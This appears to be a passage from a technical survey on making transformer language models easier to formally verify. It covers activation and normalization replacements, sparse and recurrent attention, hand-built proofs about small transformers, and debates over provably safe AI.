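Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function makes almost no difference unless the unit also has a gate. Most of the improvement comes from the gate's multiplication. In Shazeer's experiment, switching from ReLU to ReGLU lowers the loss by 0.032, and switching from ReGLU to GEGLU lowers it by another 0.012. The bilinear unit, which has a gate but no activation function, lowers the loss by 0.029 compared with ReLU. Shazeer doesn't explain why these units work better.

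Replacing the smooth curve in a gated unit with ReLU, as ReGLU does, harms a language model less than removing the product g · h. This is inconvenient for verification because the product remains an obstacle after the curve is gone. If ReGLU's gate is off, the unit outputs exactly 0 whatever h is, but if the gate is on, the output is g · h, and no further case split makes it linear.

The benchmark scores are less clear than the losses. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, ReGLU had the highest average at 84.7, compared with 84.4 for SwiGLU and 83.8 for ReLU. On the harder SuperGLUE tasks, SwiGLU led ReGLU by 0.9 points.

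Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, tested ungated activations on a larger scale. They trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, using activation functions of the form x · σ(βx). This function is Swish when β = 1, is close to GELU when β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. The models performed about equally well. Where GELU or Swish models did slightly better, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that ReLU models can match them after a little more training.

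They also put ReLU into finished models and trained these on another 30 billion tokens. Falcon 7B, which uses GELU without a gate, fell from 66.8% to 65.2% on average over nine tasks. Its feed-forward layers are now piecewise-linear, so a verifier would have no curved functions to handle in them. Llama 7B fell from 68.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the Swish in its SwiGLU with ReLU gives ReGLU, which keeps the product, so its feed-forward layers are not piecewise-linear. The nine scores printed for the original Llama average 69.9%, not 68.4%, so one of the printed figures must be wrong and the loss could be as large as 2.8 points. More training might recover part of the loss, since 30 billion tokens is only about 3% of Llama's original training.

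After the change, 94% of the neuron outputs in Falcon's feed-forward layers and 62% in Llama's were zero. This could help a verifier, because it doesn't need to split on a neuron that stays off throughout the input region. But Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the outputs on individual inputs, and a neuron that is off at one input may be on at another nearby.

### Squared ReLU

NVIDIA's Nemotron models use squared ReLU, max(0, z)². Unlike SwiGLU, it doesn't require a verifier to bound a product of two variables, and its curve has no dip or inflection point. Because the function is convex, a chord is always a valid upper bound between its endpoints, and a tangent is always a valid lower bound.

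Splitting at zero makes the negative half exact but leaves a parabola on the positive half. On [−2, 2], the chord lies up to 2.25 above the function. After the split, the largest error is 1, whereas an ordinary ReLU would have none. Exact verification is also harder in theory, because

ReLU(z)² + ReLU(−z)² = z²,

so two such neurons compute a square. By Wurm's theorem on polynomial activations, exact verification is then ∃R-hard.

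*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports better accuracy than other public models on a range of benchmarks. The model uses squared ReLU and has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. A competitive model can therefore use squared ReLU, but the result doesn't isolate the activation's effect, because the models also differ in training data and most other components.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

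A designer can train a model with LayerNorm and remove it afterwards. Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) introduced this approach, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended it to all four GPT-2 models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters.

One method replaces the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so the method changes one layer at a time and trains the model for a number of steps in between. It starts with the layers before the feed-forward networks, continues with those before attention, and finishes with the one before the output. An additional loss term pushes the standard deviations of different tokens toward the same value, so that the constant is close to most of them.

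As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned the same models for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The table shows losses on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
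| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. For a verifier, this replacement for normalization is the best one because it removes the squares, the square root and the division without adding anything. The remaining layer is affine and merges into its neighbor, as BatchNorm does.

On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, a very small number of sequences caused nearly all of the increase in GPT-2 XL's loss when LayerNorm was removed. The model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the gap in average loss shrank to 0.025.

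A verification query concerns the worst input in a region, so these few sequences matter more than the small average effect. One possible cause is that LayerNorm shrinks an unusually long vector to a standard length, while dividing by a frozen standard deviation leaves it unusually long.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removes all the internal LayerNorms of the GPT-2 models together by gradually lowering one shared gate from 1 to 0. It keeps the final LayerNorm to hold the output scale steady, and reaches losses in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues.

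The final normalization is also the easiest one for a verifier to keep. It comes just before the layer that scores every possible next token. If neither the normalization nor the scoring layer adds a constant, dividing the vector by a positive number rescales all the scores equally, so a verifier can ignore the division when checking which token scores highest. GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a constant vector β, so its standard deviation still affects the comparison, but only as a single number per token.

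### Training with a tanh-like function instead of normalization

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, avoid normalization from the start of training. They plotted the outputs of trained LayerNorms against their inputs and found S-shaped curves in the deeper layers. About 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the rest. They therefore replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT),

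γ · tanh(αx) + β,

which acts on each coordinate separately. The network learns α, a single number per layer, along with γ and β.

"Transformers without Normalization" compares RMSNorm with DyT in Llama models of four sizes, each trained on 200 billion tokens. DyT raised the loss by 0.01 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and made no difference at 34 and 70 billion. Average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were identical at every size. With DyT, the language models needed a different starting value for α and an extra learned factor after the word vectors.

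The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, compared with almost 29 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so this largest comparison might not reveal a difference that emerges only with longer training.

With DyT, a verifier no longer has to handle the squares, square root and division in normalization, and each output depends on only one input. But it must handle a tanh for every coordinate. GPT-2 Small has 25 normalization layers, each with 768 coordinates, so DyT would add 19,200 tanh functions per token, and splitting their input ranges cannot make any of them exact.

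DyT's curve can be much less steep than LayerNorm's. In the earlier example with the vector (t, −t) and t in [−0.01, 0.01], the first output of LayerNorm ranges from −0.95 to 0.95. With α = 0.5, the usual starting value outside language models, and without γ and β, DyT's output stays within 0.005 of 0. Training can make the curve steeper by raising α or γ. Unlike a frozen standard deviation, DyT also keeps each output coordinate within |γ| of β, which limits the vectors that enter attention.

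*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search for functions better than DyT, which led to erf(αx + s), where erf is a rescaled version of the normal distribution function in GELU and s is a learned shift. This function outperformed both normalization and DyT in vision, speech and DNA modeling. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) proposes an inverse-square-root curve that handles extreme values more like LayerNorm does. Both functions are S-shaped, so replacing DyT with either would not change the verifier's task much.

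Interpretability researchers have found a similar advantage in functions that act on each coordinate separately. *SCALAR* (2025) uses DyT in small language models because it reduces the computation needed for the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. With LayerNorm, the calculation would have required too much compute.

### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention gives each token the weight σ(s + b), where s is its similarity score and b is a constant, often minus the logarithm of the text length. Unlike softmax weights, these weights don't have to sum to one. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) found speech-recognition error rates close to those of softmax. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) compared the two in a Llama-style model with one billion parameters and texts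 of 2,048 tokens, and sigmoid attention was as good or better on most of the benchmarks.

Each attention weight becomes an S-shaped function of its own score, so a verifier would no longer have to handle the division or the dependence of each weight on every other score. It would still have to bound the products of queries with keys and of weights with values, and the error from those bounds would remain.

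The output of sigmoid attention can also vary more than a softmax average. If every value equals 1, softmax attention outputs exactly 1. With the same values, sigmoid attention over 1,000 tokens can output anything from 0.37 to 2.71 when b = −ln 1000 and scores lie between −1 and 1. A verifier can bound each sigmoid weight more easily, but the output range may be wider.

### Recurrent layers and the attention that remains

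Gated DeltaNet replaces attention with a memory matrix S. For each token, the layer first multiplies S by a decay factor a between 0 and 1. It then looks up the value stored under the token's key k, compares it with the new value v, and adds a fraction w of the difference. Together these steps give

S_new = a(I − w·kkᵀ)S_old + w·kvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. If all the quantities are single numbers with k = 1, a = 0.9 and w = 0.5, a memory of 4 first decays to 3.6. A new value of 10 differs from this by 6.4, so the memory becomes 6.8.

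The recurrence has no softmax, but the layer contains other nonlinearities. It applies Swish to the queries, keys and values, uses sigmoids to compute w and an output gate, and computes a with a formula that contains exponentials. It also divides queries and keys by their lengths and applies RMSNorm to the output. A verifier would therefore have to handle several divisions instead of softmax's one, as well as a product of matrices that gets longer with every token.

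Normalized keys help verification by ensuring that the matrix a(I − w·kkᵀ) never multiplies a vector's length by more than a. If a is 0.9 throughout and a, w and the keys are known exactly, an error in the memory shrinks to about 0.5% of its size after 50 tokens. In a real query, a, w and the keys also vary with the input, so a verifier can't rely on this shrinkage alone.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, after training on 480 billion tokens. One uses full attention in all 28 layers. The other two use it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of them uses Gated DeltaNet and the other uses sliding-window attention with a 128-token window. The average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9% for full attention, 51.2% with sliding windows and 53.8% with Gated DeltaNet. The Gated DeltaNet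 model beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test.

Removing three quarters of the softmax attention therefore improved the model. The remaining quarter seems harder to replace. According to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), models without any full attention may be worse at retrieving details from far back in a text. The Qwen report also says that no fixed-size memory exactly reproduces direct access to every earlier token.

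Other developers use similar proportions. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the most common choice in 2026 was to use attention in about one quarter of layers. Nemotron Nano 2 uses less attention, with 6 attention layers and 28 Mamba-2 layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid of attention and Mamba with 550 billion parameters.

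Direct access to earlier tokens makes a model harder to verify. Verifiers can search through the memory states of a purely recurrent model with a fixed number of bits per value, but a single full-attention layer rules out that search.

Improvements to recurrent layers can also add to a verifier's work. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. The new layer has a separate decay factor for each row of the memory matrix instead of one per attention head, so a verifier has more curves to bound.

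### Attention over selected tokens

Many developers now also make the remaining attention layers sparse. According to Raschka's notes on the Kimi models, Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced all 24 of K3's attention layers with a sparse version, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made the same kind of change late in training. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), 38 of the 40 layers use compressed sparse attention and the other two use sliding windows.

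*LongStraw* (2026) gives the formula that GLM-5.2, a model with 78 layers, uses to select which earlier positions to attend to. For each earlier position, 32 small scoring heads compute ReLU(q · k), and the model adds the results using varying weights. Attention then runs over the 2,048 positions with the highest totals. When there are 2,048 or fewer earlier positions, the model selects all of them, so the selection doesn't make short texts easier to verify.

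On longer texts, sparse attention could reduce the number of exponentials and products a verifier must handle, provided the model selects the same positions throughout the input region. To prove this, the verifier must bound the scores of all earlier positions, including those the model discards. If two scores near the cutoff can swap order, the output may jump, as it does when a mixture-of-experts router changes its selection.

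### Costs that appear later in training

An architectural change that barely affects loss early in training can still cause problems later. The Qwen researchers found that removing positional encoding, which gives attention the position of each token, made little difference during pretraining. After later training stages, the altered model was much more likely to generate text without stopping. Another simplification, which limited how many parallel streams of information each block could read, did almost no harm at first but became harmful with more training.

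Removing normalization or gated units from frontier models could have similar drawbacks. Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as Baroni and colleagues' largest model, and the controlled comparisons above mostly change one component at a time. A model that combines ReLU, frozen normalization and sigmoid attention could perform worse than the separate results suggest, for example because two of these changes remove limits on the size of the vectors.

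The gain in verifiability is also largely unmeasured at this scale. The replacement studies report loss, benchmark scores and speed rather than the share of properties a verifier can prove. Shi et al. and Liu et al. ran verifiers on transformers without LayerNorm's division, but those were sentiment classifiers with at most six layers.

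## Hand-built proofs about small transformers, and proposals to avoid verifying the network

The verification methods described so far, including the bounds for softmax attention, apply the same rules to every network. A person can instead work out what algorithm a particular network has learned, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do, and build a proof around it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove how accurate some very small transformers are.

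### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single softmax attention head, 32 coordinates per token, and no feed-forward or normalization layers. On average, they got 99.92% of all inputs right.

Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy rather than asking whether it fails on any input. Accuracy here is the share of all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs that the network gets right. Each proof combines a program that computes a bound from the weights with a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The simplest program runs the network on every input, which gives the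 exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

A much shorter proof uses the structure of attention. Take the input 10, 20, 50, 30. The network reads its answer off the last position, so the scores depend on the last token, 30. For any wrong answer, each token i contributes exp(sᵢ)·dᵢ, where sᵢ is its attention score and dᵢ measures how much attending to it favors the wrong answer over 50. (The last token also affects the output directly, and we can include that effect in every dᵢ because the attention weights sum to one.) The softmax denominator is positive, so the network prefers 50 exactly when the four contributions add up to less than zero. If we ignore the order of the tokens and write T(10) for the contribution of the token 10, the sum is

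T(10) + T(20) + T(50) + T(30).

This is the average of 2T(10) + T(50) + T(30) and 2T(20) + T(50) + T(30), which are the sums for the inputs [10, 10, 50, 30] and [20, 20, 50, 30]. If the network is right on both, it is also right on the original input.

The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Token order has little effect in the trained networks, so the program can assume the worst order each time. That leaves about 180,000 cases, and checking them proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

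Gross and colleagues shorten the proof further by using what the networks have learned. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and raising it by 5 multiplies it by about 480. Numbers far below the largest therefore have little effect on the output, and the program doesn't need to check them separately. If the largest number is 50 and the gap is set to 5, the program covers all numbers up to 45 in one case, combining the most attention any of them gets with the most harmful effect any of them has. It counts every input that contains a number from 46 to 49 as a failure.

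Bounding so many parts separately loses accuracy, but moving the average of one part into another before bounding them recovers some of it. Suppose we need the minimum of f + g, where f = 10y, g = z − 10y, and y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but the separate minima are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. If we first move g's average over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, from g to f, the separate minima become 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the true minimum.

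| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers combined, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Small numbers combined, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the three-number proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%.

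### Missing layers and accumulating errors

The averaging argument works because the output scores are a weighted average of one term per token. A feed-forward layer after the attention would break this, because the ReLU of an average is not the average of the ReLUs. The proofs also split each token's vector into a part for the number and a part for its position, and LayerNorm would mix the two. In a one-layer model, a program could still tabulate LayerNorm's output for all 256 combinations of number and position. In a deeper model, LayerNorm would act on mixtures of many tokens, so tabulating its output would be infeasible. Gross and colleagues leave both kinds of layer to future work.

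They report a different obstacle even in these simple networks, where small unexplained errors add up. The table of attention scores has nearly identical rows, so a single row approximates it well. The table is a product of four matrices, and approximating each matrix separately would take less computation. But the proof then has to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the resulting bound useless.

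In a simplified calculation, multiplying four leftover matrices of width 32 produces sums of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term is 1 or −1 at random, a typical sum has a magnitude of about 181, but a proof that can't use the signs has to allow for 32,768. Interval bounds get looser with depth for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical errors, which would mean giving up soundness.

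### Proofs for networks with a ReLU layer

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. The 120 permutations give 14,400 possible inputs. Their program uses an explanation of the trained network to build an idealized version with perfect symmetry. Because of this symmetry, running the idealized version once is enough to find the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every input. The program then bounds how much the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the network as correct on an input if the margin is larger than this bound.

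This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but it proved nothing for about half, although their average true accuracy was 100%. In many of these cases, Wu and colleagues found that the network didn't fit their explanation. An older explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time. Such proofs are therefore also useful for testing explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them.

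Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analyzed a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Its attention weights are constant, which leaves a layer of 512 ReLU neurons as the only nonlinearity. Most neurons apply ReLU to a cosine wave, and their waves have shifts φ spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over φ:

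∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum.

Each neuron acts like a rectangle under a curve, and a limit on the curve's slope bounds the error of each rectangle. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and covers all inputs at once. It proves that the relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. A proof can therefore use the learned structure of a ReLU layer, but this bound is more than ten times too loose and applies to the layer's output, not the model's accuracy. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized ReLU networks for the same task become perfectly accurate as their width goes to infinity, but this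 does not guarantee the accuracy of a trained network of finite width.

### Steps toward language models

So far, people have had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes to automate them with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of all layers with one shared list of features. If a layer has Lipschitz constant K, the error of this description after the layer is at most K times the error before it, plus the new error added at that layer. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound is 4 after four layers and almost 3,000 after ten. The method gives informative bounds for single feed-forward layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

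*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies automatic verifiers to sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features that people can interpret. For one layer of GPT-2, training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven upper bound on its reconstruction error by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. These guarantees cover only a region of activations that Ladner and Althoff construct separately for each layer, because verifiers can't yet carry a region of input texts through the whole model.

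*Towards Verifiable Transformers* goes further by changing the model. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU, a piecewise-linear activation, and then removed its normalization layers. These changes raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.206. He also replaced two attention heads with short programs, which raised the loss to about 3.241. The resulting model contains a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark and uses only one of the two programs. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses correctly on 1,280 listed prompts, even if every coordinate of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

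This proof covers the circuit with the rest of the model deleted. The full model can do the task in other ways, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the prompts when Somani disabled both replaced heads. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit he found needed all 144 attention heads.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with a vision model over a whole region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

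### Replacing the network with code

Some researchers want proofs for much more capable systems and hope to avoid verifying the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for building artificial general intelligence that provably meets human-specified requirements. They expect automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability to make this practical. One approach is to let a network learn a task, extract its algorithm as ordinary code, verify that code, and run it in place of the network.

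In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote the network's algorithm as Python code. His group then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. He calls this a toy example.

If the code replaces the network, the verifier no longer has to deal with softmax, GELU or LayerNorm, so designers can choose whatever architecture learns best. Mistakes in the extraction can't invalidate the proof either, because the proof is about the code that runs. But if the network stays in use, someone has to prove that it agrees with the code, which requires verifying the network.

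Architecture can still affect how easily a program can be extracted from a network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes Transformer Programs, a method that restricts a transformer during training so that it converts directly into a program. Another method recovers programs from transformers after training, but only from small ones that perform algorithmic and formal-language tasks. A proof about the extracted code also needs an exact specification, which tasks such as recognizing dogs in images lack.

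Proving things about ordinary code has become much easier. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, but none of the proofs is about a neural network.

### Putting the guarantee around the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

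Suppose a network controls the flow of water into a tank that must never hold more than 100 liters. In the world model, the level rises by at most the amount the network lets in. If the tank holds 97 liters, a simple checker blocks a proposal to add 5, because the level could reach 102, but allows a proposal to add 2. The network can have any architecture, because the checker doesn't examine its internals. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly suggest that even inscrutable AI systems could be required to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend.

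Architecture matters again if nobody can check actions one at a time. The checker in the example also needs a safe alternative, such as closing the valve, for when it refuses an action. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so a proof may have to show that the network's future decisions will also keep the aircraft safe.

### Objections and replies

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If rain can fall into the tank and the model leaves it out, the tank can overflow even though the proof above is correct. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that this problem is severe outside simple engineered systems, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,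 Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal that depends on modeling biology would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection by not requiring a complete world model. The model can leave out irrelevant detail and assume the worst about the rest. If at most 1 liter of rain can enter the tank per minute, the checker can assume that 1 liter enters every minute. This works where people know such limits. For an AI that gives medical or political advice, nobody knows how far the effects of its advice could reach, and a model pessimistic enough to cover every possibility would probably rule out almost all useful answers.

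In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so the limited use of formal methods so far may be a poor guide to their future use. Better theorem provers would make proofs easier to produce, but they wouldn't provide missing facts about biology.

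Hatfield-Dodds also objects on practical grounds. He supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He also expects developers who build only such software to lose out to those who build generally capable AI. Tegmark's proposal would address this competition through law. He wants governments to ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as they ban the sale of drugs without them. Developers who do the work of proving safety would then be at a disadvantage only against competitors whom the law doesn't reach.
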